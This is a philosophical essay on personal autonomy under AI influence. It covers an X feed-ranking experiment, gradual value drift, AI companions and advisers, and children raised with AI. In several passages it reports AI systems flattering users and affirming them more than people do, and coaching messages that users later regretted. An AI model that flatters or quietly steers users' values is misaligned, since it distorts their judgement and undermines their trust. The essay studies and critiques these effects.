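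Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested whether a feed's ranking changes what people think (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid American X users to stay on one feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, randomly assigning each to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological one with posts from accounts they followed. In all, 4,965 people completed the study. Because 76% had used the algorithmic feed beforehand, the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm off as well as on.

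Switching on the ranked feed shifted people's views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index covering policy and current events. People became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Neither party allegiance nor hostility between the parties changed detectably. A summary by the University of St.Gallen suggests that partisan identities may take longer to shift than opinions on current issues. The change in priorities looks most like a value shift, but someone can also give crime a higher priority because she now believes there is more of it.

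Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who left the algorithmic feed largely kept following the same accounts, so the algorithm can still affect what someone reads after she turns it off.

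However, nobody in the experiment switched to the algorithm and then back again. The evidence for persistence comes from people who were already using the algorithmic feed, and they may differ from those who had chosen the chronological one. Reweighting the groups to match on traits such as age and education didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. Perhaps the algorithm had never much influenced the views of people who were already using it. A better test would switch chronological users to the algorithm, then choose half of them at random to switch back.

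As with the slanted assistants, the survey didn't include the questions that Frankfurt's and Christman's tests depend on. The experiment is more useful for Dworkin's test, because it recorded what the algorithm selected. The algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Someone who reads less reporting and more campaigning may be worse at weighing a policy, although news outlets can be slanted too.

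### Steps too small to resist

Seven weeks is short compared with how long people use these platforms. Suppose the woman with the job offer never consulted a chatbot, but for two years before the offer her feed showed her more and more clips about success at work. She might not object to the change in any one week, yet be horrified if she saw all of it at once.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen. When her career conflicts with her relationship, let *w* be the weight she gives her career and 1 − *w* the weight she gives her relationship. *w* starts at 0.30 and rises by 0.005 a week for 104 weeks, reaching 0.82. Her career overtakes her relationship in week 41, which feels like any other week. Over seven weeks, the length of the X experiment, *w* would rise by only 0.035.

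Let *s* be the weight she thinks her career *ought* to have, which is the standard she uses when she reflects. It also starts at 0.30, and each week it closes a fraction *k* of the existing gap between *s* and *w*. After *n* weeks of drift the gap is:

*w* − *s* = (0.005/*k*) × (1 − (1 − *k*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

As the weeks pass, the gap tends to 0.005/*k*. Suppose she feels alienated from her priorities when it exceeds 0.10.

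| Standard she judges by | Gap after 104 weeks | Alienation begins |
|---|---|---|
| Current standard, *k* = 0.1 | 0.05 | Never |
| Current standard, *k* = 0.02 | 0.22 | Week 26 |
| Original standard of 0.30 | 0.52 | Week 21 |

With *k* = 0.1, her standard follows her priorities closely enough to keep the gap below 0.05, so she can reflect carefully every week for two years without finding anything to reject. The threshold is *k* = 0.05. If her standard closes at least 5% of the gap each week, she never feels alienated, however far *w* moves at this speed.

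A sudden change would be much easier to notice. If *w* had jumped from 0.30 to 0.82 overnight while *s* stayed at 0.30, the gap would have been 0.52. Even with *k* = 0.1, it would have taken 16 weeks to fall below 0.10. She would have had almost four months to object to a change that she never objects to when it happens gradually.

### What each theory makes of the drift

Frankfurt's test applies to each week separately, and he has no further test for how her priorities changed. If her standard keeps up with the drift, she is satisfied with her priorities throughout, so they are her own all the way from 0.30 to 0.82. With *k* = 0.02, she stops being satisfied in week 26. But if the drift ends after two years and her standard keeps adjusting, the gap falls below 0.10 again 39 weeks after the drift ends. Her priorities could then become her own again because she got used to them, without her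 having reconsidered anything. Frankfurt's requirement that she understand her own state of mind doesn't rule this out, because she may know what she now wants without knowing how she came to want it.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, raises a general difficulty for theories that rely on endorsement. A person's second-order preferences often change along with her first-order ones, so these theories have to say when she must endorse a preference. If she only has to endorse it while she has it, the test may be too easy to pass. If she has to endorse it beforehand, many people whose values changed in ways we don't normally question will fail. A happily childless man may not endorse the priorities he would have as a parent, but if he later had a child, it would be odd to say that his devotion to the child wasn't his own.

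Drift also differs from ordinary temptation. In Pettigrew's example, he wants to spend five minutes on social media, wants thirty once he has logged on, and prefers five again afterwards. His original preference comes back each time, so he can regret the lost half hour and install an app that logs him out. The woman's original priorities don't come back, and after two years she may see no reason to protect them.

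For Dworkin, the important question is why the user's standard changed. She might have watched people describe their work, thought about what they said, and concluded that she had undervalued her own. Or she might have adjusted because the feed rarely showed anyone who was glad to have put a relationship first. In the second case, the feed made her worse at weighing the considerations. But no single week's omissions would have made much difference, so Dworkin has to judge their combined effect.

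The chronological feed is the obvious baseline for judging this effect, but it becomes less neutral the longer she uses the platform because, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, a ranking gradually influences whom people follow. In the X experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. If the woman switches to the chronological feed after two years, she may find the same career coaches there. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning new users to different feeds and asking about their values every few months, though this would again give an average.

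Christman's 1991 account is hard to apply here because it isn't clear which process she would have to resist to fail its test. If the process is one week's change, she passes in each of the 104 weeks. If it is the whole two years, she might well have resisted in the first week if someone had shown her where she would end up. But probably nobody knew that then, and by the time anyone could show her the whole path, the standard she judged it by might have changed too.

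### What an adequate history would include

The 2009 version of Christman's theory seems better suited to drift, because it requires her to reflect on the value in light of its history, "adequately described". An accurate description of last week's clips would not be adequate, because she needs to know that the weight she gives her career rose from 0.30 to 0.82 and how the feed contributed.

In the model, even this may not be enough. With *k* = 0.1, her standard has reached 0.77 after two years. When she learns how far her priorities have moved, she compares their present value, 0.82, with her present standard and finds that the two nearly match. She may decide that she used to be timid. An adequate description therefore has to cover the change in her standard as well as the change in her priorities. If she learned that she would probably have approved of any priority she reached slowly enough,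 she might trust her approval less.

Still, she can't tell from a description which standard to use. By her original standard, she would reject her priorities from week 21, but she would also reject a slow change for the better. Suppose someone volunteers at a hospice for two years, and the weight he gives other people's needs rises from 0.30 to 0.82. By his original standard, he too should feel alienated in week 21, yet we would hardly conclude that his compassion isn't his own.

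Using only the current standard has the opposite fault. Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad. His approval seems a poor defence of the methods. Christman could reply that the man's love is his own even though the government wronged him, which seems right. But by the same reasoning, the woman's ambition would be her own even if her feed had been designed to produce it, provided that it worked slowly enough.

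Christman's wording suggests something in between. In the conditions that Quante quotes, a person's "diachronic practical identity", meaning who she is over time and not only this week, must organise the story of her life. We can represent this crudely by averaging all the standards she has held since the drift began. Judged by that average, she would feel alienated in week 27, even with *k* = 0.1. If we also counted the years before the drift, the date would move closer to week 21. But the volunteer would fail this test too, so averaging doesn't solve the problem.

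It seems better to ask what changed her standard, and Christman's condition about factors that distort reflection allows for this. If there were independent evidence that such feeds make people worse at noticing or weighing what matters in a relationship, her current standard would be unreliable. She should then reflect after some weeks away from the feed, with a fair account of what she had been missing. Without such evidence, her current standard would count, and her ambition would be her own even if it would have dismayed her two years earlier. In cases of drift, then, Christman's account depends on the distinction between improving and subverting reflection that Dworkin never finished drawing.

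The evidence would also have to include what she used to think. A platform's logs might show which clips she watched in week 60, but not what she would have thought of them in week 1. Like the hiring manager with her résumés, she could keep her own record. Before she starts using a feed, and at intervals afterwards, she could note how much she thinks her career should count. This wouldn't help people who have used such feeds since childhood, because they have no earlier standard to write down.

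## Companions and personal advisers that users trust and endorse

People rarely ask a feed to influence them, but many ask AI companions and advisers for help with personal matters and are glad when the answers change what they think. Suppose the woman with the job offer has talked to an AI companion every evening for a year. She asks it whether putting her career first would be selfish. It tells her it wouldn't be, and she is relieved. In another version, she took the job long ago, has come to dislike how driven she is, and asks a personalised AI adviser to help her care less about success. She welcomes the influence both times, but she wants the companion to make a judgement for her, whereas she has already decided what sort of person she wants to be when she asks the adviser for help.

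### Handing over a value judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of people handing over such judgements. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are out of line with those values. In its example of an inauthentic value judgement, someone who knows that a forest matters ecologically is deciding whether to support a development that would clear it. A conversation with an AI assistant pressures her, without her realising it, into thinking that economic needs should come first.

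Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean a person's deeper guiding principles, so they count a value judgement as authentic if it fits the principles the person already has. This test suits the companion's verdict on selfishness, since we can ask whether the woman would call her choice selfish by her own standards. But it is less useful if a year of conversations has changed those standards, because her new judgements will then fit her new values. Like Dworkin, Sharma and colleagues don't object to deference in itself. They care whether it leaves her with false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions she can't stand behind.

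A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for harm. A conversation has the potential to distort value judgements if the user delegates moral questions to the AI. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations from a week in December 2025, leaving 110,233. A stronger one rated these on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The rating is mild if a user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values, and severe if she says she trusts only its ethical guidance. The stronger model's ratings matched people's on 74% of 50 test conversations and were within one level on 96%. Coming within one level is not hard on a four-level scale, so the rates are rough.

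Anthropic estimates that about one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential for distorted value judgements. Mild cases of each kind of distortion were more common, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

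Where the potential for distorted value judgements was moderate or severe, the AI most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic". Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them. But not all of the judgements concern values. If the companion convinces the woman that her partner is manipulating her, she may leave him while caring about loyalty as much as before. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of character may or may not concern values.

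### What users liked and what they regretted

In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less directive answer. But the finding fits other evidence. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 11 language models that affirmed users 49% more than people did. The more a model flattered participants, the higher they rated its answers and the more they trusted it.

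Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted sending them and made remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Overall, 0.018% of conversations contained signs that someone had acted against their values.

They found no conversation in the main sample in which someone had clearly made an inauthentic value judgement. This is weak evidence that such judgements are rare, because the method depends on users recognising the harm before the conversation ends. If a fraction *r* of conversations leave someone with an inauthentic value judgement, and the classifiers find clear signs of this in a fraction *q* of those, then finding none in 1.5 million conversations means, with 95% confidence, that *rq* is below about 1 in 500,000.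 If *q* were 10%, *r* would be at most 1 in 50,000, but if *q* were 0.1%, *r* could be as high as 1 in 500.

The true *q* is probably small. Someone whose priorities shift over a year has no reason to complain about it on the evening it starts, and the study never followed a user from one conversation to the next. Sharma and colleagues also had no confirmed example on which to test their classifier for this kind of harm. (It did flag some cases among the rated conversations, which users liked less than average, but it is hard to know what it had found.)

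### How a companion shapes a self-image

A companion can also influence someone's values indirectly by changing how she sees herself. Leuenberger argues in *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), which she summarises in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, that people form their self-conceptions partly from how others respond to them. If friends laugh at your jokes, for example, you may conclude that you are funny. Many people now get such responses from AI companions. Replika, one of the most popular, passed 40 million users in 2025. These companions are agreeable, don't judge, and adapt to what each user likes.

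Leuenberger sees opportunities in this. Conversations with a companion revolve around the user, so they can encourage reflection much as a diary does. People may also find it easier to confide embarrassing or traumatic experiences to a companion, and they can try out ways of being that they wouldn't risk in front of others. The woman might talk as an ambitious person for an evening and find that she enjoys it.

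But an agreeable companion may not object when a user is cruel, so she may not realise that she was. It also has only her account of events, since it can't watch her with her partner or ask her sister what happened. Leuenberger therefore thinks companions are poorly suited to correcting self-deception, although she also says that reflecting with their help can uncover it. Both claims can be true, because a companion might point out that the user described the same quarrel differently in March and in May, but it can't detect something she has left out of every account.

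A self-conception is a belief, not a value, and it can be false, but it still affects what a person values. Suppose the woman has often told her companion that she always puts other people first, and it has always replied sympathetically. She may now see her ambition as a long-overdue correction. If her partner has made most of the sacrifices, she has reached her new ranking partly from a false picture of herself.

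### An adviser that asks for reasons

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes a less accommodating adviser. It would model both the user as she is and the person she aspires to be, and give advice meant to bring her closer to that person. If she asked whether to eat meat that a generous host had cooked, the answer might depend on whether she hoped to become a strict vegetarian.

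Aspirations change, though. Suppose that six months after the woman asked for help in becoming less driven, her company offers her a promotion. The adviser reminds her of her aim, and she replies that she doesn't want to be that person any more. There are three possible explanations:

- the adviser misunderstood what she wanted to become;
- she has changed her mind about it; or
- she still wants to be less driven, but the promotion is tempting and she is making excuses.

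An adviser that accepts whatever a user currently says will indulge her excuses, but one that holds her to her original aim will obstruct real changes of mind. Lang calls this dilemma the Anchoring Problem.

Lang approaches it through Agnes Callard's work on aspiration. Some conflicts arise only because a person can't have two things at once, such as a hike and a concert on the same afternoon. In others, two outlooks are directly opposed, and from within one, the other's reasons don't count at all. In his account, weakness of will occurs only in conflicts between outlooks. The woman valued both her career and her relationship, so the original job offer was more like the choice between the hike and the concert, and the adviser would have had no reason to suspect weakness. The promotion is different if she now considers status worthless and still craves it.

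Lang thinks the adviser should by default support the outlook a user endorses after deliberation, but let her challenge it. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes this is wrong. An adviser that always backed Huck's considered view would have urged him to turn Jim in.

To tell such cases apart, Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which adviser and user owe each other reasons. The adviser contributes its records of what she has said and done, and she contributes introspection and her experience of life outside the chat. It might ask whether she has met other aims that once seemed too demanding, or how she felt when the offer came. A feeling that she is betraying herself suggests weakness rather than a real change, which she is more likely to experience as the old aim becoming foreign to her. The more abrupt, important and poorly explained a change of values is,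 the more explanation the adviser expects before revising its model of her. It waits if the evidence is unclear, and it never vetoes her decision.

This seems much better than flattery, but she has to explain herself only if she gives up her aim, not if she repeats it out of habit. An even-handed adviser would sometimes ask her why she *still* wanted to be less driven.

### A hundred and thirty-two occasions

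Matthieu Queloz's commentary, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), is about unequal power, including the adviser's power over its user. In a passage that Lang quotes, Queloz imagines the adviser telling the user that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". She may find such complete recall hard to resist, even though it doesn't prove the adviser right about what she values.

Queloz also worries that personalisation leads people to treat injustices as private problems to solve by improving themselves. If the woman is exhausted because her company overworks everyone, learning to care less about success may help her but leave the company unchanged. Besides giving priority to preventing domination, he proposes that the public be able to contest the norms advisers follow, and that some civic burdens be exempt from personalisation.

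Lang replies that overwhelming evidence ought to be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives all told a user that her new attitude was out of character, or if she found the same pattern in her own journal, she should take it seriously. He thinks personalisation needn't make anyone less political, because a user may have political aims. His adviser would take in information only from its user, so outsiders could manipulate her only through the basic assumptions that any adviser needs, such as a theory of how values change. He suggests that developers may need to disclose these assumptions. He accepts that preventing domination comes first and supports public contestability, though he is unsure how far democratic control should go.

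The comparison with friends and journals is weaker than it looks. Thirty friends have seen her in different settings, and she wrote the journal herself, but the adviser may have reminded her of her aim just before many of the 132 occasions, so that they partly reflect its influence. The count also doesn't show whether she has lapsed or changed her mind, because any real change starts as an outlier. What she did after earlier disavowals would be more informative. If she had disowned her aim ten times and returned to it within a week nine of those times, she would have a good reason to wait a week.

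Lang's answer about outsiders depends on companies building the adviser he describes. He treats their compliance as a separate problem, but they have other incentives. Helen Toner, in her introduction to *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, a guest essay on her blog, expects AI companies to keep pursuing personalisation, partly to lock users in. Leuenberger points out that a provider can change or shut down a companion whenever it likes. Some users of Replika's chatbots described it as heartbreaking when updates altered the chatbots' "personality". A provider could just as easily change how an adviser decides which of a user's new values to accept, and the user might not notice.

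### Endorsing a value and endorsing its source

On Frankfurt's test, the woman's priorities are her own in both versions. In the companion version, she wants her ambition to prevail after the verdict and has no inclination to change. In the adviser version, she wanted her new priorities before she had them, and she will be satisfied with them if the adviser succeeds.

Frankfurt's test is whether she is wholehearted about her ambition, whatever she thinks of the companion. She might adore the companion and still be ambivalent about the job. The thumbs-up ratings measure approval of the conversation, so they don't show that users' values would pass his test.

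Under his theory, the adviser can also ask a more direct question about the promotion, namely which desire she wants to prevail now. If she wants her ambition to prevail, it is hers, whatever she said on 132 earlier occasions. If she doesn't but accepts the promotion anyway, she resembles the unwilling addict. She could be deceiving herself, though, so the adviser would still have to consider whether her answer was an excuse.

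### Does trust subvert reflection?

Trusting an adviser is often a good way to reflect. But people seem to trust AI systems more when those systems agree with them, and such agreement carries little information, which is a problem for Dworkin's account.

The companion's approval is weak evidence that the woman's choice is fair. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she thinks her choice is equally likely to be fair or unfair by her own standards. A frank friend approves of 90% of fair choices and 40% of unfair ones, so the friend's approval raises the probability that her choice is fair from 50% to 69%. The companion approves of 98% of fair choices and 90% of unfair ones, so its approval raises the probability only to 52%. If she gives the companion's verdict the same weight as her friend's, she becomes much too confident that she has been fair. By the criterion suggested for Dworkin's theory,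 this subverts her reflection, because it makes her worse at weighing what her partner stands to lose. If she knows that the companion approves of nearly everything and she enjoys the encouragement anyway, her reflection is intact.

There is some evidence that flattery has this effect in real disputes. Research that Sharma and colleagues cite found that people became less willing to repair a conflict after talking about it with a sycophantic model.

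Dependence can also weaken autonomy. Some heavy users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Someone who can't make such decisions alone may have lost part of the competence that autonomy requires, whatever the origin of her values. She may also adopt Claude's answers without reflecting on them. A value formed that way fails Dworkin's requirement that she identify with it after reflection, even if nothing subverted her judgment. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people with no working support from anyone else, so they had few people to ask for a second opinion. The study can't show whether isolation led them to rely on Claude or the other way round.

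Rini (2023), in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, worries about chatbots deferring to people, rather than people deferring to chatbots. She uses Kant's idea of autonomy, in which people govern themselves by reasons they can share with others. A chatbot that seems like a person but always gives in tempts its users to become petty tyrants, and she argues that this gradually weakens their self-control. She recommends treating chatbots as if they were autonomous persons, although she thinks they are mindless. If she is right, an obedient companion could damage a user's competence even if it never gave bad advice.

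Lang's adviser does better on Dworkin's test, since it points out considerations the user would rather ignore. The client also set her aim before the adviser influenced her, which gives an independent standard for judging its help. Lang recognises that a user may accept a false description of herself because she thinks the adviser knows her better than she does, and that the description may then come true. He suggests that advisers should by default keep to formal text and state facts in ways that bias the user as little as possible. Even so, the protection provided by the client's original aim weakens over time, because after two years of conversation much of what the adviser treats as her aspiration may come from its own earlier suggestions.

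### Help with telling one's life story

Christman's test depends partly on whether the woman thinks her ambition fits into an acceptable story of her life. If a companion has helped to write that story, it has influenced the standard she uses to judge its other effects on her. In the story she has told for a year, she sacrificed herself for others until she learned to stand up for herself. Her ambition fits easily into that story, so she could read every transcript and feel no alienation.

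The help itself can't be what distorts her reflection. *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, which defends a narrative account of authenticity, points out that people form their self-narratives in interaction with others and in reaction to what others say about them. For example, someone may see herself as brave partly because her grandmother always called her the brave one.

Flattery, however, may be a reflection-distorting factor. The evidence that people trust agreeable answers more, and become less willing to repair a conflict, doesn't depend on whether this woman kept her ambition, so it is independent in the way Christman requires. But it is far from showing that a year of sympathy distorts a life story, and friends flatter people too. Unlike most friends, the companion has heard only her side. She could test the story by telling it to people who were there. If her sister tells her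 who actually gave up what, and she still doesn't want to be rid of her ambition after taking this in, the ambition is probably her own. Her partner could correct her too, but he has a stake in the answer.

An adviser with complete records could supply much of the history that Christman's account requires and that was missing in other cases. It could show the client what she said in her first week, before it had influenced her, alongside each later change. But she should see the record itself and not only the adviser's interpretation. *Live Science* notes that users usually can't ask an AI system to explain how it arrived at its picture of them, and that companies tend to keep the algorithms to themselves. Lang requires his adviser to explain its doubts in a way that is faithful to how it works, which he admits has proved difficult with language models.

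### Consent to changes nobody foresaw

The adviser's client agreed to its influence, and even asked for it, but her consent isn't enough to make the resulting values her own. In Mele's example, Alice deliberately addicts herself to heroin, and for Christman her craving isn't her own once she wants to be rid of it. Consent isn't necessary either, since nobody consents to the upbringing that gave them many of their values.

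Consent bears more directly on whether the adviser wrongs her. She agreed to become less driven, and if this also makes her less competitive at tennis, she can hardly complain. But suppose that after a year she has also lost interest in her old friends, because the adviser kept describing them as people who reminded her of work. She never asked for that and couldn't have predicted it. Lang concedes that personalisation can make it hard to forecast an adviser's behaviour and influence, but he thinks this isn't a new problem, because friends, advertisers and politicians influence us constantly, often without asking. He is right, but her consent still doesn't cover changes she knew nothing about.

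It would help to ask for the user's consent again as the relationship develops. This is presumably what *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, based on a survey of 344 users of the role-play service Character.AI, means when it recommends "dynamic consent scaffolding". But by then the adviser will already have changed the person giving consent. If she has stopped caring about her friends, she may happily agree to continue. She could partly guard against this by listing at the start the commitments she doesn't want to lose by accident, and asking the adviser to warn her if her attitude to any of them changes. The list shouldn't bind her, since people are free to revise their wills and leave their spouses. After a proper warning, she may decide that she has outgrown those friends.

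Her consent also can't authorise an adviser to ignore her. Lang compares this to Mill's argument that nobody can freely sell herself into slavery. An assistant that disregarded her perspective and experience would no longer be personalised, even if she believed it knew better than she did what was right. Dworkin might still call her autonomous if she chose to obey it. Lang's claim is about what personalisation can coherently include, so the two positions are compatible.

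For Frankfurt, a user's consent to being influenced is irrelevant to whether the resulting priority is her own. For Dworkin, consent doesn't excuse an influence that made her worse at reflecting. For Christman, consent is part of the history she has to consider. If she asked for the change, she will often be more willing to accept it, but she might also feel foolish for having asked.

### What regret proves

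Suppose the woman took the job on her companion's advice and regrets it two years later. She may say that she never really wanted it. This doesn't prove that her ambition wasn't her own, because people also regret choices that were entirely theirs.

The messages in the study by Sharma and colleagues show the problem on a small scale. Some senders said the words hadn't been theirs, but many had also lost a relationship or started a quarrel. If the same message had won someone back, the sender might have been proud of it. A person who says "I regretted it instantly" gives better evidence, since she probably reacted before she knew the result. But she is rejecting something she did, and her complaint that it "wasn't me" suggests that she still had her own values and judged the message by them.

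When someone regrets a *value*, the cause of the regret matters most. The woman might turn against her ambition because the job is dull, because she has had a child, or because she has read the transcripts and seen how the companion flattered her. For Frankfurt, all three show only that she has changed her mind. For Dworkin, the first two reveal little about her original reflection, but the third is relevant if it reveals something the flattery kept her from weighing properly. Only the third bears directly on Christman's test, because she is reacting to the history of the value. Her reaction would count for less if she had read the transcripts after two miserable years, when she might have blamed anything for the move.

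Other people's disapproval can also cause regret. Leuenberger notes that people who are close to an AI companion often face shame and stigma. If the woman's colleagues laughed at her for consulting one, she might disown her ambition to distance herself from the companion. She could check whether shame is the reason by imagining that a respected teacher had given her the same advice in the same words. If she would then be content with her ambition, she is probably ashamed of its source rather than alienated from the ambition itself.

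A lack of regret proves even less. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs, and users rated such conversations above average. Someone whose standards have changed along with her priorities may likewise no longer have the standards that would make her regret those priorities. It would be more useful to show her the transcripts within a week or two of the decision, while she still remembers what she used to think and doesn't yet know how the job will turn out.

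## Growing up with AI from the start

The woman with the job offer had priorities before she used a chatbot, and someone whose standards drift with her feed could have written down her old ones. A child who uses AI systems from her first years has no earlier standards to record. Imagine Tess, who watches videos chosen by an algorithm before she can talk, learns to read with an AI tutor, and confides in an AI companion as a teenager. These systems all tend to praise achievement. At eighteen, she thinks a career should come before friends and family, and she is happy with this ranking.

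### How common such a childhood is

Parts of Tess's childhood are already ordinary. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) that 65% of parents of children aged six months to two years say their child goes online, and that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 use AI. Brookings' *Generation AI starts early* (2026) points out that the youngest children mostly encounter AI without knowing it, for example through monitors that analyse their sleep or algorithms that pick their videos. The share of American children aged two to four who watch YouTube daily rose from 38% to 51% in five years.

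Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It found that 86% use AI and 24% use it daily. Of the users, 49% had asked it for advice about their future or goals, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of this last group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. These conversations seem more likely than homework help to influence values.

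Parents may not know about much of this. Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* reports that in a May 2025 survey of American parents, only about one in ten of those with a child aged 5 to 12 said the child ever used AI chatbots. Ten months later, 58% of the 9- to 12-year-olds in the Common Sense Media survey said they had used one. The differences in age and date probably explain some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

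Nobody yet knows how such a childhood affects people's values in the long run. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so children who have had modern chatbots around them since birth are at most four years old. In a September 2025 statement cited by Brookings, researchers said there was too little evidence to determine how AI companions affect babies and toddlers. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new children each time, so it will show how one age group differs from the next but not how any child changes. Revealing Reality's *Children's Media Lives* (2026), a study for Ofcom, tries to revisit the same children every year, but it is small and starts at age eight.

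There is some reason to expect early influences to matter. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that conditions early in life shape people's core values, so a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. The differences between generations are closely linked to economic security and stable institutions, so this doesn't show that AI would have a similar effect. If AI did, the effect might take decades to become clear.

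### No earlier self to consult

We can't compare Tess's ranking with what she valued before AI influenced her, because there was no such time. AI also partly shaped her ability to reflect, since the tutor that praised her achievements also taught her what counts as a good reason.

Both are true of ordinary upbringing. A child of devout parents has no earlier secular self, and she learns to reason from the people who teach her to pray. So the lack of an earlier self doesn't show that Tess's ranking isn't her own. In one respect, her case is less troubling than that of Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her values replaced overnight, because Tess had no earlier values to lose and Beth had refined hers over years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that young children lack autonomy, which is why other people may decide for them, so Tess's tutor didn't override the settled values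 of an autonomous person.

However, the devout child will probably meet people who grew up in other ways, while Tess may not if most people her age have had similar tutors, feeds and confidants. How widespread AI is therefore matters more than how early Tess began using it, and it poses a different problem for each of the three theories.

On Frankfurt's theory, Tess's ranking is her own. She wants her ambition to prevail and has no inclination to change, and it doesn't matter how she came to be this way. He would say the same of anyone who was content with such an upbringing, so his theory doesn't imply that a whole generation lacks values of its own. But pervasive influence makes his test easier to pass. People often become ambivalent when they meet someone who lives differently and envy her. If Tess rarely has this experience, she will have fewer conflicts to resolve, and Frankfurt gives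 her contentment the same standing as the contentment of someone who has considered other ways to live.

Dworkin's theory is harder to apply. For adults, we could compare a person's reflection with what it would have been without a particular slant. But if we took away everything that formed Tess's reflection, she wouldn't reflect at all. Comparing her upbringing with the best one possible would force Dworkin to condemn every upbringing, because every upbringing leaves people worse at weighing something. A professor's children may undervalue manual work, for example.

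Comparing her with people who had an ordinary upbringing avoids this problem, but what counts as ordinary will change as AI spreads. Once most children have similar tutors, Tess's upbringing will be ordinary, so it can't count as subversive however slanted the tutors are. Using an earlier generation as a fixed baseline would show what had changed, but that generation had its own blind spots, so a difference from it wouldn't always be a distortion.

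Christman's test depends on how Tess would react to her history, but she would judge that history by standards she got from it. She could read eighteen years of transcripts and decide that her tutors had brought her up well. It would also be hard to show that anything had distorted her reflection. To count as distorting, a factor has to make people clearly worse at reflecting than ordinary human biases do, and a bias that nearly everyone shares will look ordinary.

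Christman describes some upbringings that would make a person's reflection unreliable. His examples, listed in Baumann's *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (2008), are giving someone no education, systematically punishing her curiosity about alternatives, and training her to accept only one role. Christman also suggests checking whether she can realistically imagine choosing otherwise if she sincerely valued the alternative, a check that doesn't require an earlier self. For example, we could ask Tess why a sensible person might turn down a promotion to stay near a sick friend. If she can only say that such people lack drive, we have some reason to distrust her reflection.

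Baumann illustrates a complication with Hanna, who always wants to outdo other people. Suppose her upbringing has left her unable to reflect on this desire. In the version of Christman's theory that Baumann discusses, this inability counts against her autonomy only if she would feel alienated from it on adequate reflection. If her upbringing had also taught her not to mind the inability, it would not count against her autonomy. It seems better to treat the inability as a distortion whether or not she would mind it. But this makes Christman's theory less neutral, because people from communities that discourage curiosity would fail his test more often.

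### The precedent of oppressive socialisation

Feminist philosophers have debated a similar problem since the 1980s. If a sexist society teaches a woman to want a subordinate role, it may also teach her to approve of wanting it. Marilyn Friedman and Diana Meyers, among others, argued that oppression can taint people's reflective judgements as much as their everyday decisions.

The best-known example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and moves to a new city for his job, treating her own friendships as insignificant. She tends not to form her own interests, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. Andrea Westlund observes that the wife seems entirely unambivalent about deferring, so her deference is autonomous on Frankfurt's theory.

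Paul Benson used another example against Christman's earlier theory. A successful college student feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and she spends a great deal of time and money on her appearance. Benson argued that norms of beauty are so deeply ingrained in her that she wouldn't have resisted them even if she had noticed herself acquiring them.

Rodríguez Apólito (2020) argues in *Limiting Heteronomy* that existing procedural theories suit isolated cases of manipulation or coercion, but not influences like racism and sexism that affect a person's whole development. This fits Tess, whose upbringing is much more like a culture than like hypnosis. But oppression also places unjust constraints on members of a group, usually for the benefit of others. A tutor that praises ambition too much doesn't necessarily do that, though one that steered girls away from engineering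 would. So the feminist debate helps explain why Tess's reflection may be unreliable, but it doesn't show that her upbringing was unjust.

Friedman and Meyers nevertheless kept to procedural theories. Friedman held that even a preference for a subservient role can be autonomous if it reflects what a woman "really cares about", though she thought such a woman less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. Meyers emphasised skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. She thought an oppressive upbringing might leave someone good at particular decisions but bad at choosing the overall direction of her life, because some options never seemed open to her. Tess, too, might choose sensibly between careers without ever having asked whether a career should come first.

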